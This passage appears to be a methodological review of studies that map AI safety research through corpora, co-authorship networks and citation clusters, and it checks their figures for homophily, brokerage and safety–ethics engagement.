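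Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue from this that AI safety extends older traditions of safety engineering and shouldn't be equated with existential risk. Their corpus shows that a large body of such research exists. But noise and outliers are prominent partly because the search term "robust" is common in ordinary machine learning, and they acknowledge that leaving out forums and most preprints omits a significant part of the field. Their map provides no evidence about lineages because its nodes are terms, not people. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) has a later corpus of 3,550 papers on safety and ethics.

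### Is there a current corpus of papers and posts?

A map of alignment lineages would ideally use a regularly updated corpus of papers and forum posts. The Shallow Review, an annual survey of technical AI safety, comes close. According to its *Methodology* page, the 2025 edition drew on arXiv searches, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, all Alignment Forum posts and LessWrong's posts on AI. The compilers used language models to help filter some 3,300 candidate links, but this left systematic gaps, so they checked the links by hand. They kept about 800 and sorted them into roughly 70 research agendas.

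The compilers tried automatic clustering but were dissatisfied with the results. The agendas in their survey can reflect shared methods, shared aims or ties among leaders and collaborators. They describe the 2025 grouping as less "charisma-based" than before and more focused on types of solution. That may make the survey easier to use, but it also makes it less like a map of who influenced whom.

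The Alignment Research Dataset, from the volunteer project StampyAI, also combines arXiv papers with forum posts. But one of its maintainers wrote in the comments on *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* that the public copy was out of date and that the code did not yet collect comments. The post's author has started using that code to add forum posts to the Claude database. *The Guardrail* updates daily but takes its papers from arXiv and two conferences, and the open-source pipeline *alignment graph* uses only arXiv. As of December 2026, none of these corpora is continuously updated with both papers and posts.

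| Corpus | Size | Years | Sources | Inclusion rule | Who drops out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riedel and Deibel | About 360 core works, 570 others | Core: 2016–2020 | 17 organizations, reviews, bibliographies | Motivated by the safety of TAI | Authors with near-term motives; most bloggers |
| Kirchner and colleagues | 2,845 analyzed | To March 2022 | arXiv, Alignment Forum | Bibliographies and judgment for papers; all posts except event notices | Authors who published only in reports, books or other blogs |
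| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | 383 | To November 2023 | Web of Science, Scopus, references | Keywords, then reading | Forum writers; most authors with only preprints |
| *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* | 1,178 | 2020–March 2025 | Five companies, six universities | Organization, then language model | Researchers elsewhere, unless they co-wrote with an insider |
| Roytburg and Miller | 6,442 | 2020–2025 | 12 conferences | Keywords, then language model | Authors with only preprints, journal articles or posts |
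| *What holds AI safety together?* | 200 | 2015–2025 | Landmark papers, forums, reading lists | Hand-picked canon | Newcomers and authors of lesser-known papers |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | 2,328 | 2019–2026 | Three conferences | Language model | Authors with only workshop papers, preprints or posts |
| ETO | About 56,000 | 2019–2024 | English-language academic articles | Trained classifier, broad definition | Authors of agendas, policy work, posts or work in other languages |
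| *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* | Nearly 4,000 | From 2020 | About 350 starting papers and works citing them | At least three citations to the starting papers, then language model | Authors outside that citation network; most forum writers |
| Shallow Review's *Methodology* | About 800 links | December 2024–November 2025 | arXiv, forums, link lists | Technical safety, checked by hand | Policy researchers; people with no public output that year |

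Most of these corpora leave out people who write only on forums, so maps built from them cannot show whom those people taught. A map-maker can check how much this matters by building the network twice, from a narrow and a broad corpus, and seeing which people stay central. Commenters on *What holds AI safety together?* suggested such a test, and its authors said they planned to run one.

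## What do co-authorship maps of AI safety show?

Two studies have mapped co-authorship in AI safety. Two doctoral students at Columbia University mapped the hand-picked canon of 200 papers and concluded that researchers who move between institutions connect the field. Roytburg and Miller mapped 6,442 conference papers and found that safety and ethics researchers mostly work separately. Both could be right despite the apparent conflict, because the first study divides researchers by employer and the second by topic. But several of their main figures depend on which authors or links are counted, and neither study records who trained whom.

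### One component of 1,815 authors

The students published their map on LessWrong in 2026 and asked readers to check the underlying list of papers. The map covers 1,815 authors at 363 institutions and uses the square-root weight for its edges. Over 95% of the authors belong to a single component, which the students took as a sign of a densely connected community.

The selection of papers may explain much of this result. One method was to search Google Scholar for the work of prominent researchers, and any two papers found under the same name share an author, so they automatically fall into the same component. Long author lists also make connections more likely, because one shared author is enough to link two papers. The 200 papers have 1,815 distinct authors, so they must average at least nine authors each.

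A large component is also weak evidence that a network is dense. If each of the 200 papers shared one author with the next, they would form a single component, even though authors at opposite ends of the chain would be many co-authorship links apart.

### Do people with several affiliations hold it together?

The students report that authors who list different affiliations on different papers make up less than 10% of all authors but over 60% of those above the 75th percentile of betweenness centrality. Most authors with changing affiliations moved in mid-career, while a minority were graduate students who published first and then went to a company or nonprofit.

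These percentages cannot both refer to all 1,815 authors. A tenth of them is about 181 people, and the top quarter is about 454. Even if all 181 were in the top quarter, they would make up only 40% of it, not 60%. They could make up 60% of a group only if it had about 300 members or fewer.

The likely explanation is that most authors have a betweenness of zero. Someone with one paper in the corpus is linked only to that paper's other authors, who are all linked to one another, so no shortest path passes through that person. (In the four-paper example, B, C and D had one paper each and all scored zero.) If more than three-quarters of authors score zero, the 75th percentile is zero and the group above it is everyone with a positive score. Alternatively, the students may have left out the zeros before calculating the percentile. Either way, they compared people with at least two papers to a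 population made up mostly of people with one.

This weakens the finding, because an author also needs at least two papers to show different affiliations on different papers. If 300 authors had two or more papers, and 180 of them had changed affiliation, people with several affiliations would be 9.9% of all authors but 60% of repeat authors. If every repeat author had a positive score, people with several affiliations would also be 60% of the connectors, even though changing affiliation had made no difference to anyone's position.

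The students report that the pattern holds at every threshold they tried, but a higher threshold doesn't solve the problem, because people with very high betweenness tend to have more papers and so more chances to appear under a second affiliation. A better test would compare authors with the same number of papers. People who move between a university and a company plausibly connect the two, but the published percentages don't show how much they matter.

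### Universities at the center, companies at the edge

The students' second network links institutions. Each paper adds ln(1 + *ab*) to the edge between two institutions, where *a* and *b* are the numbers of its authors from each. This weighting assumes that a collaboration is stronger when it involves more pairs of people. A paper with five authors from each institution adds ln 26, or about 3.3, while a paper with nine from one and one from the other adds ln 10, or about 2.3. The largest connected component contains 95.6% of the institutions.

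Elite universities rank highest in this network by eigenvector centrality, which gives an institution a high score if its neighbors also have high scores. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the most papers but rank much lower, and the students call the companies' research insular. That inference is reasonable, because a company that works mainly with its own staff will produce many papers but few links to other institutions.

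But the universities' lead could also come from a few very large papers. A position paper with one author from each of 30 universities links every pair of them, which adds 435 edges and raises all their scores. Perianes-Rodriguez and colleagues found that 0.05% of publications could change the shape of a university network, and the same check would be easy here. The students also acknowledge that fellowship programs, which draw mentors from universities and companies, may make universities look more central than they are.

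The students' other result for institutions is an assortativity of 0.087. Assortativity compares the share of links that join nodes of the same type, *s*, with the share expected by chance, *e*:

r = (*s* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

The assortativity coefficient is 1 if every link joins nodes of the same type and about 0 if type makes no difference. If the types here are sectors, such as universities and companies, and chance would put half of all links within a sector, a coefficient of 0.087 means that about 54% of links are within a sector. The students read this as support for the idea that collaboration across institutions holds AI safety together.

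But links between colleagues at the same institution disappear when each institution becomes one node. The figure therefore shows only that institutions have little preference for their own sector when they work with others. Companies could still do most of their work internally. The figure is also consistent with the students' observation that academic and company authors form separate clusters in the network of individuals, which includes links between colleagues.

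### From network to "trading zone"

The students conclude that AI safety resembles a trading zone, in which universities, companies and nonprofits exchange knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy while remaining independent. Joint papers show only part of this exchange, because an author list doesn't show who provided the money or computing power.

The idea also predates the map. Anna Thieser, one of the two students, presented it with the sociologist Gil Eyal in March 2025, according to Stanford PACS's *Technology, Culture, and Power Speaker Series* (2025). Their talk drew on 168 job postings from 80,000 Hours, a careers organization. The postings asked for people who combined academic rigor with industry innovation, and independent thought with teamwork. The network is a second source of evidence for the same interpretation, but the students already had that interpretation in mind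 when they examined the network.

The students promised a follow-up with corrected data and new graphs. The nearest thing to one is *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, an abstract for a conference session in August 2026. It combines the collaboration map with an analysis of safety experiments and the study of job advertisements, and repeats the claim that people with "hybrid credentials" connect academia and companies. It contains no revised figures, and the students do not appear to have published any as of December 2026, so the figures in the original post are best treated as provisional.

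Thieser told readers that the students chose co-authorship over citations because it was easier to interpret and because they were studying "collaboration structure rather than influence". They had considered citations but could not find a convincing way to adjust the counts for a paper's age, and a citation may be approving or critical. One reader had noticed that Anthropic appeared close to Oxford on the map and DeepMind close to Berkeley, and suggested historical reasons. Thieser agreed that this was worth investigating. A lab hiring a professor's students could produce such closeness, but so could a few joint projects between established researchers.

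### How Roytburg and Miller labeled researchers

Roytburg and Miller released their study in December 2025 and published it in conference proceedings in July 2026. They start from the view that safety research treats alignment as a problem of control, while ethics research treats it as a problem of justice. They ask whether the researchers are also divided along these lines.

They scored each paper by dividing the number of safety keywords it matched by the total number of safety and ethics keywords it matched. Papers that scored 1 were labeled safety, those that scored 0 ethics, and those in between mixed. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed papers. They then combined the scores of each author's papers and labeled the authors in the same way.

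| Authors | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One paper | 8,401 (52%) | 6,261 (39%) | 1,464 (9%) | 16,126 |
| Two or more papers | 1,233 (27%) | 1,003 (22%) | 2,328 (51%) | 4,564 |
| All | 9,634 (47%) | 7,264 (35%) | 3,792 (18%) | 20,690 |

The jump in the mixed share from 9% to 51% comes largely from the labeling rule. One keyword from the other list is enough to make an author mixed, so someone with six safety papers would lose the "safety only" label if one abstract contained the word "transparency". People who publish more are more likely to be labeled mixed in this way.

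Roytburg and Miller built their network from only the people in the second row. They left out the 16,126 people with a single paper (78% of the total) because including them would have made the network very sparse. They acknowledge that the results may represent newcomers less well.

This is a serious omission for research lineages. Someone who writes one conference paper during a mentoring program and publishes nothing else in the corpus disappears from the network, along with the tie to their mentor. A mentor with ten such students would appear to have trained nobody. In the four-paper example, the rule would remove B, C and D and leave only the edge between M and A. The students' 200-paper map keeps people with one paper, although those people always have zero betweenness.

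### What does 83.1% homophily measure?

The main result is 83.1% homophily in the author network. Roytburg and Miller take this to mean that more than four in five collaborations are between authors who work only on safety or only on ethics. That is hard to reconcile with a network in which 51% of authors are mixed. If 83.1% of links joined single-field authors, those authors would need, on average, at least five times as many links as mixed authors. Mixed authors are unlikely to have so few links, because having more papers makes an author both more connected and more likely to be mixed.

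Two other published figures help to identify the denominator of the 83.1% figure. Of the links that involve a safety researcher, 73.5% join two safety researchers, and the equivalent for ethics is 68.2%. Suppose these percentages count only safety–safety, ethics–ethics and safety–ethics links. Then for every safety–ethics link there are 0.735/0.265 = 2.77 safety–safety links and 0.682/0.318 = 2.14 ethics–ethics links. The share of links within a field is (2.77 + 2.14)/(2.77 + 2.14 + 1), or 83.1%, as reported. The same relation holds, within rounding, for all nine other sets of homophily figures in the study, so the denominator has no separate category for links to mixed authors.

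Most plausibly, Roytburg and Miller assigned each mixed author to either safety or ethics for this calculation, perhaps according to which keywords were more common in that author's papers, though the published methods describe no such step. Leaving the mixed authors out would have left no safety–ethics links and made homophily 100%. Under the published labels, a safety-only author and an ethics-only author can never have written a paper together, because the keywords in a joint paper count toward both authors' labels.

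If this is right, 83.1% is a share of all links in the network, but many of those links involve people who have worked on both subjects. The result would mean that authors who lean toward safety mostly write with others who lean the same way, which is a milder division than if each author worked on only one subject.

Roytburg and Miller report that homophily is significantly higher than in both of their null models but do not give the null models' values. The link ratios above allow an estimate of the rate expected by chance. Safety researchers account for about 55% of all link ends and ethics researchers for 45%, so random links would stay within a field about 51% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²). The assortativity is therefore about 0.66, compared with 0.087 in the students' network of institutions. The two values are compatible because researchers may readily work with people in other sectors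 who share their topic.

However, the 51% baseline is too low because the papers that link authors also determine their labels. Suppose two authors share one paper, each has written one other paper with different people, and a coin toss decides every paper's topic. If the shared paper is on safety, each author's other paper will also be on safety half the time. Otherwise, the author has one paper of each kind and could fall on either side. Each author therefore ends up on the shared paper's side three times in four, and the two match 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). The labeling adds about 12 percentage points even though neither author prefers either topic. Authors who wrote both papers together would always match.

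The observed 83.1% is well above 62.5%, so the division is probably real, but this imaginary case is much simpler than the actual network. Conferences may also account for part of the division. Two of the 12 venues specialize in AI ethics and society or in fairness, and they published 1,349 of the 6,442 papers. People who attend the same conference have more chances to work together, whatever their views on control and justice. A null model that shuffled labels only among people who publish at the same conferences would separate the effect of conferences from the effect of views.

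Roytburg and Miller also linked papers that share an author. Homophily was lower in this network, at 71.2%, which they attribute to a few people who write separately for both audiences. One such person can connect many papers even if their safety co-authors never write with their ethics co-authors. This matters for tracing lineages because a researcher can bring a method from one community to the other even when the two never publish together.

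### Do a few brokers connect the two fields?

Roytburg and Miller found the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers and counted how many ran through the best-connected authors. The top 1% (about 46 people) were on 58.0% of the paths, and the top 5% (about 228) were on 88.1%. The abstract attributes a similar figure to 5% of papers, but the published table is about authors. They concluded that contact between the fields depends on a small elite.

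Their null models point to a different explanation.

| Share of cross-field paths through | Real network | Labels shuffled | Edges rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

With the safety and ethics labels shuffled at random, the top 1% of researchers still carry 52.9% of the paths, so about 46 people would still appear to be essential brokers even if the division were arbitrary. The actual division adds 5.1 percentage points for the top 1% and 1.7 for the top 5%. Both differences are statistically significant but small.

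Most of the concentration therefore comes from the shape of the network. When the network is rewired so that everyone has the same number of co-authors but different ones, the top 1% still have a share of 38.3%, so having many co-authors explains much of the concentration. The rest of the real network's 52.9% share reflects how the collaborations are arranged. Such concentration is normal. Newman found in physics that the people with the highest betweenness were well ahead of those just below them, and that 98% of an average author's shortest paths went through the author's ten most important collaborators.

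Roytburg and Miller also call the connection fragile, because the share of paths through the top 1% falls to zero when they remove the 100 authors with the most co-authors. But it falls to zero in both null models too, and the measure seems to keep tracking the original top 1%, who can't be on any path once removed, so the zero would be inevitable. For the top 5%, removing 200 authors reduces the share from 88.1% to 50.8% in the real network, from 86.4% to 47.5% with shuffled labels, and from 77.0% to 18.3% with rewired edges. The real network loses slightly less than the shuffled one and much less than the rewired one, although Roytburg and Miller write that it declines far faster than the null models.

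A falling share is also a poor measure of fragility, because the remaining paths may go through other people. The number of safety and ethics researchers still connected at all after each removal would be more informative. Another of their results comes closer to this: removing the 400 authors with the most co-authors, about 9% of the network, increased homophily from 83.1% to 90.7%. This suggests that these authors form a disproportionate share of the links between the fields. They are also the most likely to have supervised others, but the network doesn't show whether their students became interested in both subjects through them.

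### How far apart are the two groups?

The third test measures distance: 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected by five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. The preprint included figures for other distances that the proceedings version omits.

| Steps | Safety–safety pairs | Ethics–ethics pairs | Safety–ethics pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
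| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five and seven steps, an ethics researcher is more likely to reach a randomly chosen safety researcher than another ethics researcher. This looks more like a tightly connected group of safety researchers and a looser group of ethics researchers, with many routes between them, than two separate communities. On average, pairs within a field are more likely to be connected than pairs across fields at every distance, but by seven steps the difference is only one percentage point and no longer statistically significant.

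The 21.5% baseline may also exaggerate the separation. Shuffling labels among a fixed set of people should give roughly the average of all their pairs. Weighting the table's three groups of pairs by the numbers of safety-only and ethics-only authors gives an average of about 18.5% at five steps. The baseline is higher, probably because the shuffling also included mixed authors, who tend to be better connected. Compared with 18.5%, safety–ethics pairs would fall short by less than two percentage points instead of 4.6.

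Roytburg and Miller also calculated weighted distances and found that safety–ethics paths were consistently longer. These distances are harder to interpret because Roytburg and Miller describe the weight of an edge as the inverse of the number of joint papers, and the distance as the inverse of the weight. Taken literally, this would put two people further apart the more papers they had written together, a problem that counts of steps avoid.

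The study provides good evidence that authors tend to write with people who work on similar topics, but much weaker evidence that only a handful of brokers connect safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller caution that their findings concern social and institutional separation, not necessarily a lack of intellectual exchange, because people can learn from work without collaborating with its authors.

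### Is AI safety different from other research?

Neither study compares AI safety with another field, but researchers have mapped enough other fields to put some of the figures in context. One of these figures is the share of authors in the largest component. In the table below, *Mapping the co-evolution* covers AI research from 1998 to 2017, and *Beyond coauthorship* covers transportation research since 1967.

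| Network | Authors | In largest component | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety canon | 1,815 | Over 95% | The Columbia students' map |
| AI in neuroscience | 871,282 | 93% | *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (2023) |
| Biomedicine | About 1.5 million | 93% | Newman |
| Physics preprints | 52,909 | 85% | Newman |
| Transportation, authors with two or more papers | 41,551 | 67% | *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) |
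| Computer science preprints | 11,994 | 57% | Newman |
| AI, 1998–2017 | 17,316 | 11% | *Mapping the co-evolution of artificial intelligence, robotics, and the internet of things* (2020) |

The AI safety canon has the largest share of authors in its largest component, but only by a small margin. The two networks of AI research below it, at 93% and 11%, are so far apart that differences in how people collaborate are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The share also depends heavily on how completely a corpus covers its field. Newman's computer science data came from a database to which only about 160 institutions contributed, and he suggested that missing papers explained the low figure. The share can also change over time. *Beyond coauthorship* reports that the largest component in transportation research grew from 3.4% of authors in 1975 to 67.4% in 2025. A high share is to be expected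 in a canon chosen for its prominence, with nine or more authors per paper.

The relation between companies and universities is a more useful comparison because the students regard it as central to AI safety. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, examined about 127,000 AI preprints from 2021 to 2025. In a typical month, 15% to 25% had authors from both sectors. The average team grew from 4.4 to 5.5 authors over the period. In 2025, the average was 4.8 authors for university-only papers, 7.0 for papers from both sectors and 7.7 for industry-only papers.

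Larger teams are more likely to include both academic and industry authors by chance, so Maganur and Kejriwal compared the observed share of mixed teams with the share expected if teams formed at random. For example, if 85% of authors are academics and 15% work in industry, a random team of five includes both unless all five come from the same sector, which gives a probability of 1 − 0.85⁵ − 0.15⁵, or about 56%. If 20% of five-author papers include both, the ratio of observed to expected is 0.36. In the real data, the monthly ratio was usually between 0.23 and 0.37, with no sustained increase. The language model they used could not determine the sector of about a third of the papers. When they estimated the missing labels from hand-checked samples, the ratio rose to between 0.33 and 0.47.

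Maganur and Kejriwal interpret these low ratios as evidence of a divide that the cost of computing may be reinforcing. But their baseline assumes that authors choose one another regardless of affiliation. People in every field write mostly with colleagues, so we should expect a ratio below one in almost any field. The ratio would be more informative if someone also calculated it for AI safety and compared the two results. The students have not reported how many of their 200 papers have authors from both a company and a university, though anyone with the list could count them.

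Other studies suggest that such a comparison would depend on the venue. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, examined 20,549 papers from two general AI conferences between 2010 and 2023. They extracted affiliations from the papers themselves because databases often lacked them. Of these papers, 1,919 (9%) had authors from both industry and academia. The share rose from around 2018, peaked in 2020 and 2021, and then declined. Microsoft Research Asia and Alibaba had the most joint papers, with more than 500 each, while Google had 57. Academics led most of the collaborations.

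The pattern also varies by subject. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers 106,622 conference papers from 2000 to 2024. In this sample, collaboration with industry shrank in machine learning, while companies have a strong role in research on the web and information retrieval. The apparent insularity of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind could therefore be a feature of AI safety, of machine learning or of these particular companies.

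There are fewer points of comparison for the division between safety and ethics. Li and colleagues found that computer vision papers cited their own subfield about 5.3 times as often as chance would predict, and language processing papers about 4.6 times. These figures measure citations rather than collaborations, so they can't be compared with the 83.1%. But they suggest that established parts of AI research are inward-looking too, and nobody describes the separation of vision from language as a schism.

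A direct test would apply the same method to safety and to another area of AI. Thieser has said that the students want to include a comparison case, and has mentioned blockchain research, AI capabilities research and another area of computer science as candidates. Capabilities research would be the most informative about shared personnel, since many companies and universities do both. But Thieser noted that because the two fields are close, capabilities research is a weaker outside check on whether safety's position between institutions is special or typical.

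## What do citations and forum links show?

People can take up a question or a method from someone they have never met. Co-authorship maps miss this kind of influence, but a citation can record it and show which work came first. However, authors may cite an earlier result to extend it, to attack it, or to include it in a list of background reading because reviewers expect to see it there. A citation is therefore weak evidence that one work descends from another until someone reads the sentence around it.

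As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that traces citation paths through alignment research. The available evidence comes from clusters, counts and forum rankings that researchers made for other purposes.

### Are citations too ambiguous to use?

*What holds AI safety together?*, written by Columbia students, avoids citation data partly because it studies collaboration, a reason that doesn't apply to a study of lineages. It also objects that citation counts are hard to adjust for a paper's age and that a citation's meaning is ambiguous. These problems are more serious, but both have partial solutions.

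A paper from 2016 has had ten years to collect citations and a paper from 2025 has had one, so their totals aren't comparable. One remedy is to compare papers only with others from the same year. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* does this by defining top-cited articles as the 10% with the most citations in each publication year. Alignment research may need shorter periods, since a forum post can attract replies within days. A study avoids most of the problem if it follows links from paper to paper instead of ranking papers by their citation totals.

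Researchers can reduce ambiguity by classifying citations by their purpose. In *Extracting the evolutionary backbone of scientific domains*, Jiang (2023) trained language models to recognize the function of each citation. Some versions of the network kept only important citations, such as those to work that a paper extends, uses or takes as its motivation. Others dropped incidental ones, such as background. Jiang looked for main paths (the most heavily traversed chains of citations) in three areas of computational linguistics. The filtered and unfiltered networks gave complementary views, and combining them gave a more precise and comprehensive result. Nobody seems to have tried this on alignment papers, but Jiang's results suggest classifying citations before using them, rather than discarding them because they are ambiguous.

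Hostile citations can also show influence, because an interesting mistake can shape the questions other people work on. A researcher who spends years refuting a mentor's solution still got the question from the mentor. Three pages of hostile discussion are better evidence of influence than a polite mention in a list of twenty papers.

Missing citations are harder to deal with. When a method becomes standard, people use it without citing where it came from, so a citation network can miss later work in its lineage. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) gives a possible example in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. A count of arXiv papers on RLHF rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, which the post attributes to RLHF becoming ordinary practice instead of a safety topic. Many researchers who use RLHF today have probably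 never read the papers that introduced it, and some won't cite them.

A commenter on the students' post argued for using citations because, even after strict filtering for relevance, they would bring in many people whom the students' 200-paper canon leaves out. Google Scholar lists about 5,000 papers that cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the papers in the canon.

### Citation clusters at CSET

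The most detailed citation study of safety research, Toner and Acharya's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022), is now several years old. It used the Map of Science from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which groups publications from six databases, including arXiv and a large Chinese collection, into clusters based on their citation links. CSET made these clusters for science as a whole, and Toner and Acharya then searched for the ones that contained safety research.

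They started with three areas. Robustness research tries to keep AI systems from failing in unusual or hostile conditions, interpretability research tries to explain how they work internally, and reward learning has a system infer its goal from people instead of receiving a fixed one. For each area they listed keywords, such as "adversarial example" and "inverse reinforcement learning". They found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. They then read the titles of 20 to 30 papers from each cluster and cut the list to 13, since some clusters were about subjects such as spelling correction. Finally, they read random samples of titles and abstracts and dropped clusters in which less than 40% of papers were relevant, which left eight clusters with 15,197 papers.

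| Area | Subject of cluster | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, data poisoning and backdoors | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | Testing and verifying machine-learning systems | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Making models, especially neural networks, easier to understand | 3,521 | 86% |
| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
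| Reward learning | Robots that learn from and work with people | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | Inverse reinforcement learning, feedback and demonstrations | 1,352 | 81% or 56% |
| Reward learning | People teaching robots | 435 | 62% or 59% |

(The study gives two different shares for each of the last two clusters. The choice makes little difference to the whole, which contains about 12,700 relevant papers with the higher figures and 12,400 with the lower ones.)

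The most-cited works give some idea of what connects the research in each area. In robustness, they are two papers that introduced adversarial examples, *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2014) and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015). Two of the first paper's authors wrote the second with a new collaborator, citing the first and developing its idea further. This is about as good as public evidence of continuity gets, but it only covers those few authors. The second paper had more than 6,000 citations by 2022, and most of the people who cited it presumably had no personal tie to anyone who wrote it.

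Reward learning draws on older work. Two of its three most-cited works are early papers on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system observes behavior and infers the reward that would explain it. Andrew Ng wrote one with Stuart Russell in 2000 and the other with Pieter Abbeel in 2004. Abbeel later had the second-highest number of articles in one of the clusters that Kirchner and colleagues found in the alignment literature, so author names and citations together connect work from 2000 with alignment research two decades later.

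Much of the work in between was not about alignment. All three reward-learning clusters belong to research on human-robot interaction, and Toner and Acharya thought much of this work had other aims, such as making robots more responsive to individual users. They called reward learning an awkward fit for the label "AI safety". Riedel and Deibel's rule about motive would exclude many of these robotics researchers from the lineage.

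In interpretability, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2014) had more than twice as many citations as the next work. Toner and Acharya describe it as the field's usual reference on the subject. Authors often cite a usual reference out of habit, so its citation count needs to be interpreted carefully.

#### The cluster on AI risks

Toner and Acharya came across a cluster that failed their test because CSET classified fewer than half of its papers as being about AI. It contained 1,268 publications on AI risk, superintelligence, the philosophy of intelligence and the future in general, and they judged 41% of these relevant to safety. The most-cited work by far was Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, a popular book from 2005, followed by *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*.

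Moravec's book probably ranks near the top because of a single observation, that tasks people find hard can be easy for computers and vice versa. Toner and Acharya suspect that many publications cite the book only to mention this paradox. If so, a lineage drawn from these citations would show Moravec as an intellectual ancestor of researchers who took only that observation from him.

*Concrete Problems* aimed to turn philosophical worries about AI into technical problems that machine-learning researchers could work on, yet it sits with Kurzweil and Bostrom and not in any of the technical clusters. Each paper on the map belongs to only one cluster, so a paper that connects two groups has to go with one of them, and its links to the other no longer show. Anyone tracing how ideas moved from philosophy into machine learning would have to go back to the individual citations.

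The clusters also inevitably change over time, because each new paper adds citations to older ones and can move them into different groups. CSET revised the map in August 2021, after Toner and Acharya had chosen their clusters but before they published, so the clusters in the table no longer exist in that form. The study lists the closest match to each in the new version. The study also predates most current research on language models. Its keywords included "corrigibility", "wireheading" and "specification gaming", but no cluster devoted to such problems passed the screening.

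### What the newer counts measure

ETO, which now publishes the Map of Science, has since replaced this keyword search with the trained classifier described earlier. It has published three rounds of figures, beginning with *The state of global AI safety research*.

| Years | Safety articles | With US authors | Average citations, safety | Average citations, all AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | 40% | 33 | 16 |
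| 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | 30% | 28 | 16 |
| 2019–2024 | About 56,000 | 21% | Not given | Not given |

The rounds don't form a reliable series. The percentages imply about 12,000 articles with US authors in the first round and 13,500 in the second, but the third lists only 11,829. American output is unlikely to have shrunk as the period moved forward through years of rapid growth, so the drop more likely reflects a change in the data or in how completely they record authors' countries. ETO calls its figures estimates and notes that some articles lack country information.

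The average citation counts show how much attention safety articles received, but not from whom. A few highly cited papers can also raise an average substantially. In ETO's most recent figures, Carnegie Mellon's 675 articles averaged 91 citations and Meta's 214 averaged 181. This might mean that Meta's typical safety paper has more influence, or that Meta published a few widely used tools. Only the patent figures track citations from one kind of work to another. Patents cite 10% of safety articles and 7% of AI articles generally.

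An earlier study, *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens* by Juric and colleagues (2020), used keyword searches to count papers on each topic. Such counts can show the order in which topics grew, but not whether one developed from another.

Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, did use citation totals. They searched Scopus for "AI safety" or "safe AI" and analyzed 608 publications from 1995 to June 2025. These had 3,971 citations in total, or 6.5 each on average, compared with the average of 28 that ETO reported for its much broader corpus. Part of the gap is due to age, since more than half of the 608 appeared in 2024 or 2025.

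Azmi and colleagues also report an h-index of 32, meaning that 32 of the publications had at least 32 citations each, and a g-index of 46, meaning that the 46 most-cited publications together had at least 46², or 2,116, citations. So fewer than 8% of the publications received more than half of all the citations.

Their list of the most influential authors ranks people by number of publications, not citations, and puts Roman Yampolskiy first with 25. The University of Louisville, where Yampolskiy works, also has a total of 25, which ties it with Oxford as the leading institution. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is in the top 20, although they were two of the three most productive institutions in the students' canon. Someone looking for the founders of a lineage would get entirely different names from these two corpora.

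In the study's one sentence directly about citations between groups, Azmi and colleagues report that governance papers form relatively isolated clusters with less than 10% cross-referencing. But the sentence accompanies a map of keywords that appear together, and the methods section describes maps of co-authors and keywords, not of papers that cite one another. The figure is weak evidence without an explanation of how they obtained it.

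### Do safety and ethics papers engage with each other?

Roytburg and Miller found that safety and ethics researchers mostly write papers separately, but left open whether they learn from each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied that question more directly, using 3,555 papers up to July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers are the complete proceedings of two conferences since 2018, while the 1,780 safety papers combine a peer-reviewed collection with papers from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

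The language model GPT-6 Luna read each paper and gave it two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions or the tension between the two fields. A paper that never mentions the other field gets 1, one that cites it only in passing gets 2, and one whose central topic is the relationship between the fields gets 4. The integration score measures how far a paper brings the two fields' concerns into one framework. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high and lower scores as low, so the two scores together sort the papers into four categories.

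| Category | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

(The table omits 19 papers whose full text was unavailable.)

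Overall, 95.4% of papers fell into the disengagement category. The model recorded references to the other field in 25% of ethics papers and 40% of safety papers, but it still classified about 85% of those papers as disengaged because they mentioned the other field without discussing its positions. Treating citations as a sign of influence would therefore have greatly overstated how much the two fields engage with each other.

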